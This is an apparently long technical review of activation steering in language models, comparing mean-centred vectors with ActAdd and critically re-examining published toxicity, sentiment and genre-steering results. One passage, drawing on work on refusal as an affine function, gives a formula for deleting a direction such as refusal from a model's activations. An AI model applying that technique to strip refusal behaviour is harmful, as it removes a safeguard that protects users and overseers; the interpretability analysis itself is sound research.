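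The experiment is small, and 90% is a heavy skew, but such a skew is not unusual. For example, a dataset of polite writing collected from customer service e-mails would be close to 100% one topic.

Xenos and colleagues ran the test to motivate a method of their own, which tries to remove such confounds without topic labels. For a target concept t, it builds the matrix

A_t = S_t − r · (average of S_c over the other concepts)

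where each S measures how widely one concept's examples scatter around the grand mean in every direction, and r sets how much the other concepts count. The directions in which A_t is largest are those in which the target's examples scatter more than the others' do. The method keeps only the part of the centred vector that lies along these directions. Topics tend to vary within the other concepts too, so it discards most of the topic. On the skewed data it scored 0.543, and its cosine with the topic was 0.071. It needs labelled examples of several concepts, and enough of each to estimate the scatter.

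The same paper has evidence on how to choose reference texts in general. The standard difference of means subtracts the average of examples without any concept. Subtracting the grand mean instead did better on AxBench in all three instruction-tuned models tested (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B). Judging by the gains reported for each step, the improvement was between 0.17 and 0.30 points. This is probably because all the concept examples have features that examples without a concept lack, and only the grand mean includes those features.

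In a separate trial of the full method on 20 concepts, adding 5 to 10 other concepts as references brought most of the benefit. The score was 0.811 with 10 reference concepts, 0.814 with 20, and lower with 50. The reference concepts affect both the grand mean and the matrix A_t, so this trial does not show how many are enough for the grand mean alone.

### First tokens and the length of the texts

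Texts can also differ in length, and averaging over all token positions can make that difference part of the vector. The cause is a few extreme values called massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes them as occurring in only a small number of tokens and often exceeding typical activations by several orders of magnitude. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they reach about 400 in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

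Depending on the model, massive activations occur at the start of the text, whatever it contains, or at delimiter tokens. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that they are confined to a few fixed dimensions, appear after several early layers and shrink again near the last one. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) finds them in LLaMA2-7B from the output of layer 2 onwards. The middle layers, where steering is often applied, therefore contain them.

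The first token makes up a larger share of a short text than of a long one, so its activation has more effect on the mean. Suppose one dimension holds 400 at the first token and 0 everywhere else. If the target texts have 50 tokens each, the target mean in that dimension is 400/50 = 8. If the reference texts have 1,000 tokens each, the reference mean is 0.4. Subtracting leaves 7.6, which comes from the difference in text length rather than content. If the wanted feature contributes 2 to the vector in other dimensions, the cosine between vector and feature is 0.25. With target texts of 200 tokens, the difference falls to 1.6 and the cosine rises to 0.78.

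Jorgensen and colleagues do not mention excluding first tokens and link to no code of their own, so it is unclear whether they took any precaution. The problem could arise in their comparison of eight-line stories with web pages. However, their vectors' top tokens matched the genres, which suggests that it did not overwhelm the result in the cases they printed.

ActAdd avoids the problem because the start marker cancels, and CAA avoids it by using only the activation at the answer letter. But Xenos and colleagues average over every position, so their vectors could also reflect a difference in length between the texts for each concept.

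The simplest remedy is to leave the first token out of both averages. Some models also have massive activations at delimiters, so the averages for poems and prose might still differ because of line breaks and punctuation. For those models it is safer to drop every position whose activation is many times longer than the median. Cutting the target and reference texts to the same length also works for the first token, since it then contributes equally to both means. An engineer can check a finished vector for the problem by looking at its largest entries. In the 50-token example, a single dimension accounts for 94% of the vector's squared length.

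### Properties with no opposite

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, sometimes backtrack, abandoning one approach and trying another. It's hard to write a prompt for the opposite of this behaviour.

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) made a vector for backtracking from the models' own output. They gave 500 tasks, from logic puzzles to creative problem solving, to three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They then used GPT-4o to label the passages in which a model backtracked, expressed uncertainty, tested an example or brought in outside knowledge. For the target mean, they averaged activations over the backtracking passages and the token just before each one, where the model switches to the new behaviour. They took the reference mean over the full set of reasoning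 chains.

Subtracting a set that includes the target examples may look like a mistake, but it is harmless. If a fraction p of all tokens belongs to the target, the overall mean is p·mean(A) + (1 − p)·mean(rest), and therefore

mean(A) − mean(all) = (1 − p)·(mean(A) − mean(rest))

Subtracting the mean over all tokens gives a vector with the same direction as subtracting the mean over only the non-target tokens, but 1 − p times as long, where p is the fraction of tokens that are targets. Venhoff and colleagues then rescale their vectors to the length of the overall mean activation, so this difference in length disappears. The same relationship holds for Xenos and colleagues, whose grand mean also includes the target concept.

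On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors made the models backtrack, express uncertainty and test examples more often, and subtracting them had the opposite effect. It probably helped that the reference texts were the same model's reasoning about the same tasks. If Venhoff and colleagues had subtracted the mean for ordinary web text, the backtracking vector would also have contained everything that separates a chain of reasoning from a web page, such as its vocabulary and first-person deliberation. Their reference texts remove those differences but not the effect of position, since a model can backtrack only after it has tried something.

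Emotions pose a similar problem, because anger has several possible opposites, including sadness. Xenos and colleagues built vectors for a set of basic emotions, using a benchmark based on 2026 work by Anthropic researchers on emotion concepts in a language model. Each emotion's vector starts from its mean minus the grand mean over the classes, which amounts to subtracting the average of the other emotions. For anger, this removes what emotional texts have in common and leaves what is specific to anger. To make a flat text more emotional, an engineer would need neutral reference texts instead, because subtracting the grand mean would remove the general emotional quality they want to add.

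### When the aim is to remove a direction

Adding a vector to an activation leaves the activation's own offset in place, which is harmless. Some steering methods instead delete a direction from the activation, and for these methods the offset also matters during generation.

To delete a direction r of length 1, the program measures how much of it the activation contains and subtracts that amount:

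h' = h − (r·h)r

The activation then has a component of zero along r. This treats zero as neutral, meaning the value that a text without the behaviour would have. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* points out that zero is usually not neutral, because typical activations lie far from it and most behaviours are normally present to some degree.

Suppose activations have two dimensions and the offset lies along the first, so that the average activation on ordinary text is h = (10, 0). If the direction to delete is r = (0.6, 0.8), then r·h = 6, and deleting r turns (10, 0) into (6.4, −4.8). This moves an ordinary activation a distance of 6, to a point where the model may never have had an activation.

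Mean-centring does not prevent this, because a centred vector is not necessarily at right angles to the offset. The two are at right angles in the four-axis example, so deleting love from (10, 0, 0, 0) changes nothing. There is no reason to expect them to be at right angles in a real model.

The remedy is to reset the component to its value at a reference point h₀ instead of to zero:

h' = h − (r·h)r + (r·h₀)r

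With h₀ = (10, 0), the ordinary activation stays at (10, 0). *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* sets h₀ to the mean activation of examples without the behaviour. In one recurrent network, plain deletion produced gibberish, while the corrected version produced readable text. Plain deletion did less damage in Llama 2, so the size of the problem varies between models. An engineer using the correction has to keep the reference mean as well as the steering vector made from it.

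## Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

Adding the vector v to the activations, h' = h + c·v, requires choosing the layer, the token positions and the strength c. These choices depend on each other. For example, activations grow from layer to layer, so a strength that works well at layer 6 may have little effect at layer 30. Published settings are therefore useful mainly as starting points for a search.

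### The layer

Turner and colleagues tested the choice of layer most directly with their wedding vector, the activations for "weddings" minus those for a space. They added it at strength 1 to one layer of GPT-2-XL at a time and had the model continue "I went up to my friend and said" for 40 tokens. The vector worked even at the first layer. Its effect peaked at layer 6, where more than 90% of the continuations contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering, and declined at later layers.

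Layer 6 is only an eighth of the way through the model's 48 layers, although the same paper describes the middle layers as the most effective. The anger vector was added at layer 20, the 9/11 conspiracy vector at layer 23 and the Eiffel Tower vector at layer 24. Turner and colleagues suggest that more abstract properties need later layers. That is plausible, but they usually searched only layers 6 to 24, with strengths from 3 to 20, so those searches cannot show that the second half of the model is worse.

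The decline after layer 6 may also occur because the steering vector is shorter relative to the activations at later layers. Turner and colleagues found that for "Anger" minus "Calm", the ratio of the vector's length to that of the activation it changes falls over the forward pass. If the wedding vector behaves the same way, strength 1 is a weaker push at layer 30 than at layer 6, and the sweep compares different amounts of steering as well as different layers.

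The layers used for mean-centring vary even more. Jorgensen and colleagues used layer 3 of 12 in GPT-2 Small to change the genre of stories, layer 15 of 28 in GPT-J for short word tasks such as naming a country's capital, and layer 25 of 32 in Llama-2 7B for a fantasy example. They published a comparison across layers only for GPT-J, and they do not state which layer they used for their toxicity tests.

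A first search should probably include layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model. The search for a new vector can start from the layer and strength that worked for an earlier one, because Turner and colleagues found that the same settings work fairly well for similarly abstract properties in the same model.

### Where to add the vector

ActAdd adds its row of vectors starting at the beginning of the user's prompt. When Turner and colleagues tried later positions, the steering became stronger, but changing the last position broke the syntax. They guess that a vector at the last position cannot pass through attention in the usual way before the model predicts the next token. Jorgensen and colleagues always add their vector at the final token, yet the model's stories still move towards the new genre.

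Neither paper tests both kinds of vector in both places, so the conflict is unresolved. One possible explanation is that an activation also carries information about which token should come next. The vector from "Love" would then favour tokens that tend to follow that word, and adding it at the last position would directly raise their scores for the next token. A mean over thousands of positions averages over thousands of different next tokens, so it contains little information about any one of them.

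It is also unclear what "the final token" means once the model starts writing. Jorgensen and colleagues do not say whether they repeat the addition for each generated token, and they link to no code of their own that would settle it. Their description fits three procedures:

- The program adds v once, at the last token of the prompt, and changes nothing afterwards.
- The program adds v at the last position in every forward pass and stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. Each generated token is the last one when the program processes it, so the whole reply is steered, much as in CAA.
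- The program adds v at the last position in every forward pass but recomputes the whole text each time. Only the newest position is steered, and the earlier ones go back to their normal activations.

A strength of 65 could be mild in the first procedure and excessive in the second, so anyone who reports a strength should also name the procedure.

### Where to record the activations

The token positions where activations are recorded to build the vector are a separate choice, and they can matter a lot. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) kept the steering operation the same and changed only the text and the positions used for recording. It tested 20 targets, including mentioning cats, writing with many emoji and refusing requests, on three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. A reply counted as a success only if it showed the target and was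 still normal, readable text.

In the table, "instruction" means a request such as "Answer every question in an emoji-heavy style" followed by a question, and "answer" means a reply that complies with the request.

| Text | Activations recorded | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | Last token | 0.476 |
| Instruction only | Mean of all tokens | 0.333 |
| Instruction and answer | Last token | 0.248 |
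| Instruction and answer | Mean of all tokens | 0.426 |
| Answer only | Last token | 0.216 |
| Answer only | Mean of all tokens | 0.198 |

The mean over answers that show the behaviour did worst, and it is the closest of the six options to mean-centring's recipe. However, its score is an average over several ways of turning activations into a vector, including a plain mean with nothing subtracted, so it does not measure mean-centring itself. All six scores are averaged this way, so the ranking is more informative than the individual numbers.

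Ye and colleagues conclude that the best activations come from just before the model produces the behaviour. They tested this on 16 tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, in which the behaviour ends once the answer appears. Activations from just before the answer steered far better than an average over text that included the answer. In emoji-heavy writing, however, the behaviour continues throughout the answer, so positions in the middle of it also come before more emoji. That may be why the mean over instruction and answer did well.

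This fits two recipes from earlier sections. CAA records activations at the answer letter, before any explanation of the answer, and the backtracking vector included activations from the token just before each change of approach.

The same study suggests a more closely matched reference text. To steer towards dogs, Ye and colleagues wrote an instruction and three examples about dogs, followed by a question and the unfinished reply "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". They recorded the activation at the last token and subtracted the activation for the same text without the instruction and examples. The difference mostly represents the expectation of a dog. In Gemma-2-9B, steering with the plain mean of such activations succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 60% for an ordinary contrast with negative examples and 86% for the matched subtraction. The methods had the same ranking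 in Llama-3.1-8B (17%, 35% and 55%) and Qwen2.5-7B (41%, 58% and 73%).

These are the best scores from a search over layers and strengths, so a user with a single preselected setting should expect lower scores. For a target with a clear starting point, recording activations just before that point seems well worth trying. Fantasy has no such point, and the study did not test story genres or base models like those Jorgensen and colleagues used.

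### Why strengths of 5, 65 and 80 are not comparable

Jorgensen and colleagues searched for the strengths that gave the least toxic text from GPT-2 Small. They chose 5 for ActAdd's "Love" minus "Hate" vector, 65 for a mean-centred vector made from loving texts and 80 for one made from non-toxic comments. These strengths can't be compared directly, because each multiplies a vector of a different length.

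Averaging makes a vector shorter. Suppose that, apart from the offset, the activation for "Love" has a loving part of length 2 and a token-specific part of length 20, and the activation for "Hate" has only a token-specific part, also of length 20. Subtracting one from the other leaves both token-specific parts, which together have a length of about √(20² + 20²) ≈ 28 if they are unrelated. In a mean over 10,000 tokens that share the loving part but have unrelated token-specific parts, the token-specific parts shrink to about 20/√10,000 = 0.2, and the vector has a length of about 2.

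ActAdd at strength 5 then changes the activation by about 140, and the mean-centred vector needs a strength of about 70 to do the same. These numbers are made up, and Jorgensen and colleagues publish no vector lengths, but the shrinkage follows from their description of an activation as a feature, an offset and noise.

Strengths are not comparable within one method either. Jorgensen and colleagues used a strength of 60 for stories in GPT-2 Small and 3 for the fantasy example in Llama-2 7B.

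A better measure is the relative norm, the length of the change divided by the length of the activation:

ρ = c·|v| / |h|

With |v| = 30, |h| = 200 and c = 5, the relative norm is 150/200 = 0.75. At a later layer with |v| = 45 and |h| = 600, c = 10 gives the same relative norm. An engineer should measure |h| at the positions the vector will change, leaving out the first token if it has massive activations.

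Two vectors with the same relative norm can steer by very different amounts, because the relative norm measures the total change to the activation, including any part that doesn't lie along the intended direction. In the example with "Love", both vectors change the activation by 140, but the push along the loving direction is 5 × 2 = 10 for ActAdd and 70 × 2 = 140 for the mean-centred vector.

### What normalisation leaves of the prompt

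Each attention and feed-forward step starts by normalising, or rescaling, the activation. GPT-2's layer normalisation subtracts the average of the activation's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation and applies learned scales and shifts. Llama models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square. Both divisions give the activation a standard length, so a larger steering vector reduces the prompt's contribution to the result.

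If the added vector v is at right angles to the prompt's activation h, their sum has length |h|√(1 + ρ²), where ρ = |v|/|h|. Normalisation then shrinks the prompt's part to 1/√(1 + ρ²) of its usual size.

| Relative norm | Size of the prompt's part | Angle between h and h' |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 6° |
| 0.5 | 89% | 27° |
| 1 | 71% | 45° |
| 2 | 45% | 63° |
| 10 | 10% | 84° |

Above a relative norm of about 2, increasing the strength changes the activation's direction very little, because the activation already points mostly along v. It still makes the running sum longer, so later layers, which add outputs of roughly their usual size, have less influence on the sum's direction.

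Turner and colleagues report a case close to the last row of the table. Their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector, added at layer 20 with strength 10, was nearly ten times as long as the activations it changed. They estimate that the vector determined about 90% of the result after normalisation, which agrees with a share of 10/(10 + 1), and they were surprised that the model still worked.

A relative norm of 10 is less surprising given how few positions were changed. The prompt was "I think you're", and the added vectors covered only the start marker, where the vector is zero, and the next two tokens, "I" and "think". The activations at "you" and "'re" were unchanged at layer 20, and the model predicts the next token from the activation at "'re". The result therefore does not show that the same relative norm would be safe at the last position or throughout a reply.

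### A random vector of the same length

Adding a vector this large might change the output whatever its direction. To check, Turner and colleagues drew random vectors from a normal distribution, scaled them to the length of the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at each position, and added them at the same place. When the random vectors matched the steering vector's length at strength 1, they saw little effect on the text over many runs. When the random vectors matched its length at strength 10, the text changed noticeably but was about as coherent as without steering.

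Turner and colleagues also ran dozens of prompts and measured how much each vector changed the next-token probabilities. The random vector changed them more than the anger vector did, so a large change does not show that steering has worked. The researchers take the result as evidence that the anger vector is more targeted.

The random-vector control supports the claim that the direction matters, but it is a lenient test of how much disturbance the model can take. In GPT-2-XL's 1,600 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of only about 1/√1,600 = 0.025 with any given direction, so it barely affects any single feature. Turner and colleagues also tried the difference between the activations for the keyboard mash "fdsajl; fs" and a space, scaled to a length comparable to strength 1, and this vector disrupted the text. A stricter control is a vector made in the same way as the steering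 vector, but for an unrelated property, and scaled to the same length.

### Angle and length

Adding a vector changes an activation's direction and length, and a single strength controls both. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separates the two effects in seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, using difference-of-means vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment.

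They first trained linear probes to recognise these properties. Probes trained on activations scaled to length 1 did almost as well as probes trained on the original activations, while probes given only the length did little better than chance. The direction of the activation therefore carries nearly all the information about these properties.

This suggests setting the angle instead of c. Let γ₀ be the cosine between h and v before steering, and γ the cosine we want afterwards. With v scaled to length 1, the strength that reaches γ is

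c = |h|·(γ√(1 − γ₀²)/√(1 − γ²) − γ₀)

When |h| = 200 and γ = 0.5, a token with γ₀ = 0 needs a strength of 115, but one with γ₀ = 0.3 needs only 50. Using 115 for both gives the second token a cosine of 0.68.

The addition also makes the activation longer, by 15% for the first of these tokens and by 40% if the target is 0.7. Some newer methods instead rotate the activation towards v, which keeps its length the same. Aparin and Gaintseva compared such a rotation with addition at the same cosine for every token. At high cosines, the rotation raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) much more than the addition did.

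They then kept the angle fixed and varied the length. At a cosine of 0.7, making the rotated activation 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while the scores for the steered property changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Since 20% was the largest increase they tried, the best increase could be larger.

Their explanation, which they did not test, is that a longer activation has more room for the rest of the context. One problem with this is that the next layer normalises its input, which discards the length. In models such as Llama, length can only have an effect through the running sum, where it determines how far later layers can change the activation's direction.

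However, they also found that the model behaved much the same whether or not they restored each activation's original length after adding the same fixed vector at every token. Length seems to matter mainly when a method forces every token to the same large angle. Ordinary addition gives no good reason to restore the length afterwards, but recording the angle as well as c is useful. They compared probes across layers, but steered at only one layer, three quarters of the way through each model.

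### A different strength for each activation

The formula above adapts the strength to each token instead of keeping it fixed. It needs no training, but the engineer still has to choose the target cosine.

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, instead learn how the strength should depend on the activation. Their method, CLAS, keeps the steering vector fixed and computes

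c(h) = w·h + b

where w and b are learned separately for each layer. Suppose w·h is −2 times the positivity of the activation and b is 4. An activation with positivity 0 then gets a push of 4, and one with positivity 2 gets none. In one demonstration the method made one field of a structured reply more positive and another more negative, which a single fixed strength could not do.

Hsu and colleagues learned w and b from ten prompts with example completions for each task. Across 11 tasks, including step-by-step arithmetic and writing C++ code, CLAS was more accurate on average than a fixed strength in all four models. This held for all three ways of making the vector, including a difference of means.

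Part of CLAS's gain over the fixed-strength method may come from learning a separate rule for each layer, rather than from adapting the strength to the prompt. The fixed-strength method used one value at every layer. Hsu and colleagues also tried a method called DSAS, which varies the strength with the input but multiplies it by one value shared across layers, and it did no better than a fixed strength. The comparison does not measure how much CLAS would improve on steering at a single, well-chosen layer. CLAS also needs example completions and a training step, which ActAdd and mean-centring avoid.

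### A sweep that stops on effect and fluency

Jorgensen and colleagues chose their strengths by toxicity alone. A classifier can rate meaningless text as harmless, so this kind of search may pick a strength that stops the model from writing properly. Ye and colleagues use a safer measure, which counts a reply as a success only if it meets the target and is readable.

The following made-up sweep at one layer shows the difference:

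| Relative norm | Shows the target | Readable | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 98% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 97% | 44% |
| 1 | 70% | 94% | 66% |
| 2 | 85% | 70% | 58% |
| 4 | 90% | 30% | 25% |

Selecting the strength by the target alone would give a relative norm of 4, at which most of the text is unreadable. Counting only replies that are readable and meet the target gives a relative norm of 1.

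A practical sweep for either kind of vector goes as follows:

1. Fix the recording and insertion positions, and decide whether to repeat the addition for generated tokens.
2. Pick three layers, about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model. Make a vector at each, and measure |v| and |h| there.
3. At each layer, start at a relative norm of 0.25 and convert it to a strength with c = ρ|h|/|v|. For additions at a few early positions, the search may have to go much higher than for additions at every position.
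4. Generate about 100 replies to varied prompts. Score each for the target and for readability, and do the same without steering.
5. Double the relative norm and repeat. Stop when the share of replies that meet both conditions falls, or when readability drops more than a few points below its unsteered level.
6. Try values on either side of the best setting and keep the lowest strength that does about as well as the best. With 100 replies, a success rate of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, so small differences between settings mean little.
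7. Run the control vector of the same length at the chosen setting.
8. Score the chosen setting once more on prompts that played no part in the search, because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high.

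## What the two methods did to the output

Jorgensen and colleagues compared ActAdd and mean-centring in their toxicity test with GPT-2 Small. The mean-centred vector made from loving text did best. But the two methods also differed in many ways besides how the vector was made, so the result doesn't show which way of making it is better. The other tests in both papers compare a method with an unsteered model or with different kinds of techniques. The results date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest model with measured results has 8 billion parameters.

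### Toxic comments in GPT-2 Small

Jorgensen and colleagues took 100 online comments labelled as toxic, kept the first half of each and dropped the longest, which left 95. GPT-2 Small then continued these openings under five conditions:

| Condition | Vector | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Centred loving text | Mean of 500 loving texts minus mean of ordinary text | 65 |
| Uncentred loving text | Mean of the same 500 texts | Not listed separately |
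| Centred non-toxic text | Mean of non-toxic comments minus mean of ordinary text | 80 |
| ActAdd | "Love" minus "Hate" | 5 |
| No steering | None | None |

GPT-3.5 wrote the loving texts, each four lines long. The ordinary text was 200 web pages from a copy of GPT-2's training data. One classifier rated how positive the continuations were, and another rated how likely they were to be toxic.

The centred loving vector gave the most positive and least toxic text of the five conditions. The centred non-toxic vector also reduced toxicity, but without making the text much more positive. This suggests that the choice of target dataset can separate "not abusive" from "affectionate". Jorgensen and colleagues published these results only as plots, so it is hard to say how large the differences are. They describe the centred loving vector as superior to all the other methods, but elsewhere they call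 mean-centring "comparable" to ActAdd.

Comparing centred and uncentred loving text is the best test of centring, since both vectors come from the same 500 texts. But the paper gives only one strength, 65, for "loving" steering. If that strength applied to both vectors, the uncentred one changed the activations far more, because it still contained the offset, and its poor result may be partly due to too high a strength.

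The comparison with ActAdd is weaker. ActAdd used one pair of words and mean-centring used 500 texts, so averaging alone could explain the better result. Subtracting "Hate" also removes most of the offset from an ActAdd vector. The two methods also added their vectors at different positions, because Jorgensen and colleagues ran ActAdd with its original code.

The researchers chose the steering strengths by toxicity alone and mention no separate set of comments for the final test. They also did not score fluency. One of the comments breaks off after "why are you such an evil". Without steering, GPT-2 Small finished the question with "person?" and then wrote about being born in the early 1980s. With ActAdd it wrote "-looking and unique-sounding names are among the most popular and least". With the centred loving vector it wrote "She was so she loved her". All three continuations are inoffensive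 and would probably score well on a toxicity classifier, but only the unsteered one is readable.

The classifier may also have been biased towards the non-toxic vector. Its training data was the Jigsaw comments, a public collection labelled for toxicity, and the non-toxic target texts also came from Jigsaw data. A vector could therefore score well by making the model's output resemble the comments labelled non-toxic in the classifier's training data.

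The test moderately supports centring a mean before using it, but it gives little reason to prefer a centred mean to a contrast pair. A fair comparison of the two would need the same placement, a similar amount of data and a fluency score for both.

### Weddings and other topics

The demonstrations in the ActAdd paper are the best results of a search. Turner and colleagues picked 12 vectors that they thought showed distinct abilities, left out one because its first three completions were unimpressive, and printed the other 11. Some of these vectors did not work in Llama-1 13B. The paper's counts over many completions are better evidence than the demonstrations.

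In the wedding test, a continuation counted as a success if it contained at least one of nine words, such as "bride", "marry" and "honeymoon". The rise to more than 90% at the best layer is large, but the prompt helped. Turner and colleagues chose "I went up to my friend and said" because it gave the model a chance to mention weddings.

A further experiment by Turner and colleagues shows how much the prompt matters. They added the first part of the wedding vector, varying its length from none to all of the 1,600 numbers, and generated 100 completions for each of six prompts. As they added more of the vector, wedding words became more frequent, and these words appeared sooner on the original prompt than on the other five. On the original prompt, the first 1,120 numbers also produced more wedding words than the whole vector did. The researchers suggest that weddings fit more easily into a chat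 with a friend than into text about topics such as dieting trends.

The vector also changed the model's predictions on ordinary web pages, which had no opening designed for it. Added at layer 16 with strength 1, it made "bride" about five times as likely on average and "wedding" nearly three times as likely. Two unrelated tokens, "OG" and "08", became at least twice as likely. Turner and colleagues guess that the model stores these two tokens in directions that overlap with the wedding direction.

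For other topics, the vectors came from single words. GPT-2-XL completed the opening "Did you know that", and GPT-3.5 classified each completion as on or off topic. With 100 completions per topic and a strength of 2, steering raised the share of on-topic completions by roughly 5 to 20 percentage points for every topic except art, where it did not help.

That is far below the wedding result. Part of the gap probably comes from the measure, since a completion can contain the word "married" without being about weddings. Some of the rest may come from using a more neutral opening and not searching for the best layer and strength for each topic. An engineer who uses default settings on a new topic should expect something closer to 5 to 20 points than to 90%.

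### Toxicity in OPT and Llama 3

Turner and colleagues then tested "Love" minus "Hate" on two larger models, OPT with 6.7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. The models continued 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web sentences that often lead to toxic text, and the researchers repeated the sampling five times.

Toxicity is a score from 0 to 1 from Perspective, an online service that rates comments. Disfluency is the continuation's perplexity under a GPT-3 model, so lower is better. Relevance is the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings of the prompt and the continuation, so higher is better.

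| Method | Model | Toxicity | Disfluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | OPT | 0.134 | 8.9 | 0.369 |
| Prompting | OPT | 0.200 | 54.3 | 0.294 |
| ActAdd | OPT | 0.112 | 13.8 | 0.329 |
| PREADD-S | OPT | 0.134 | 51.7 | 0.290 |
| PREADD-D | OPT | 0.122 | 56.6 | 0.326 |
| FUDGE | GPT-2 Medium | 0.128 | 22.1 | 0.329 |
| Air-Decoding | GPT-2 Large | 0.185 | 48.3 | Not given |
| No steering | Llama 3 | 0.114 | 6.3 | 0.391 |
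| ActAdd | Llama 3 | 0.108 | 6.7 | 0.365 |

PREADD, FUDGE and Air-Decoding adjust the probabilities of the next token rather than the activations. To do this, PREADD contrasts the model's predictions with and without an extra prompt, and FUDGE uses a classifier that predicts whether the finished text will have the desired property.

ActAdd reduced toxicity by about 16% in OPT and 5% in Llama 3. In OPT it also raised disfluency by 55% and reduced relevance by 11%. The side effects were smaller in Llama 3, but toxicity also fell less, by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unsteered Llama 3 was only slightly more toxic than steered OPT.

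Turner and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results on detoxification in their abstract. ActAdd does have the lowest toxicity in the table for each of the two models, but most of the figures for other methods come from other papers, where text was generated differently. Turner and colleagues set top-p to 0.3, so at each step the program drew only from the most likely tokens that together held 30% of the probability. They also penalised tokens that had already appeared. The text in the other papers was drawn from the full range of tokens, with no such penalty.

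Sampling only from likely tokens makes text more predictable, which lowers its perplexity whatever the steering method and may also make it less toxic. The fluency scores also came from different models, because OpenAI had withdrawn the model that the PREADD paper used.

In the table, prompted OPT has a disfluency of 54.3, six times that of unsteered OPT. An added instruction alone is unlikely to raise disfluency that much, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in sampling and scoring. The table therefore does not show that ActAdd is more fluent than PREADD or reduces toxicity better than a prompt.

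Turner and colleagues also left out a method with a reported toxicity of 0.043, less than half of ActAdd's. They could not reproduce the result, which is a good reason to leave it out. They also said its disfluency of 54.6 was too high for practical use, but that standard would also exclude PREADD-D, the closest competitor in the table.

The significance test does not resolve these problems, because it compares five repeats of ActAdd with a single published figure that it treats as exact, and it ignores the different settings. The fair comparison, between steered and unsteered text from the same model, supports a small reduction in toxicity.

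### Reversing the sentiment of film reviews

The second half of the state-of-the-art claim is about sentiment. The aim was for OPT and Llama 3 to continue each of 1,000 IMDb film reviews with the opposite sentiment. "Success" is the share of continuations that a classifier judged to have that opposite sentiment.

From positive to negative:

| Method | Success | Disfluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
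| OPT, no steering | 0.175 | 8.95 | 0.430 |
| OPT, ActAdd | 0.432 | 24.2 | 0.387 |
| OPT, prompting | 0.307 | 53.5 | 0.298 |
| OPT, PREADD-S | 0.631 | 68.4 | 0.253 |
| FUDGE | 0.532 | 25.1 | 0.311 |
| Llama 3, no steering | 0.138 | 5.8 | 0.437 |
| Llama 3, ActAdd | 0.268 | 8.6 | 0.354 |

From negative to positive:

| Method | Success | Disfluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, no steering | 0.445 | 9.38 | 0.423 |
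| OPT, ActAdd | 0.564 | 20.95 | 0.363 |
| OPT, prompting | 0.365 | 50.9 | 0.287 |
| OPT, PREADD-S | 0.624 | 67.1 | 0.258 |
| FUDGE | 0.551 | 22.7 | 0.320 |
| Llama 3, no steering | 0.417 | 6.09 | 0.426 |
| Llama 3, ActAdd | 0.669 | 15.2 | 0.275 |

Turner and colleagues claim the best result for steering text from negative to positive. On OPT, the only model on which both methods have a score, ActAdd reached 0.564 and PREADD reached 0.624. ActAdd scored higher than PREADD only on Llama 3, where it reached 0.669, but nobody ran PREADD on that model. The claim therefore depends on comparing ActAdd on a newer model with PREADD on an older one, which is weak evidence that ActAdd is the better steering method.

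PREADD and FUDGE both beat ActAdd at steering text from positive to negative sentiment. Turner and colleagues write that the only method to beat ActAdd was much less fluent, which is true of the methods that ran on OPT, where only PREADD was ahead. But FUDGE scored 0.532 to ActAdd's 0.432, with nearly the same disfluency.

The fluency comparison with PREADD has the same problem as the one in the toxicity test. Turner and colleagues say that PREADD makes fluency seven times worse, but they divide PREADD's disfluency, taken from the PREADD paper, by that of unsteered OPT under their own, more restrictive sampling. PREADD is only about 1.3 times as disfluent as prompted OPT, whose disfluency also comes from the PREADD paper.

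The unsteered rows reveal a complication in the success scores. Unsteered OPT turned 44.5% of the negative reviews positive but only 17.5% of the positive ones negative. A fair measure of steering is therefore the gain over the unsteered model:

| Model | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 26 points | 12 points |
| Llama 3 | 13 points | 25 points |

ActAdd shifted sentiment in both directions in both models, which is stronger evidence than any of the rankings. The gains also show that neither direction is always easier.

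The appendix of the ActAdd paper lists a gain of 21 points for OPT from negative to positive, but the published scores rise from 0.445 to 0.564, a gain of 12 points. Its figure of 25 points for Llama 3 is correct. The OPT figure may have been calculated from an earlier baseline. Turner and colleagues found a much higher unsteered score for OPT than the PREADD paper had reported, and decided to use their own. A baseline of about 0.35 would have given a gain of 21 points.

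Steering raised disfluency by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7. In the direction with the highest success, it also cut Llama 3's relevance from 0.426 to 0.275, almost as low as PREADD's. Some loss is unavoidable, because a happy ending to an angry review resembles the review less than an angry ending would. But Llama 3's relevance fell far more than OPT's in this direction, so its success score of 0.669 may partly reflect text that drifts away from the film.

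### Stories that change genre

Jorgensen and colleagues tested mean-centring on tasks for which, they say, a counter-prompt is hard to find. In the first, they gave GPT-2 Small the first half of a story in one genre and added a vector for another genre while it wrote the next 80 tokens. They tried steering from fantasy to science fiction, from sports to fantasy, and from science fiction to sports.

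To measure the effect, they made a list of word stems for each genre. Each stem had to appear at least twice in that genre's stories and never in the other two genres' stories. In all three experiments, steering produced more words from the new genre's list and fewer from the old one's. These results also appear only as plots.

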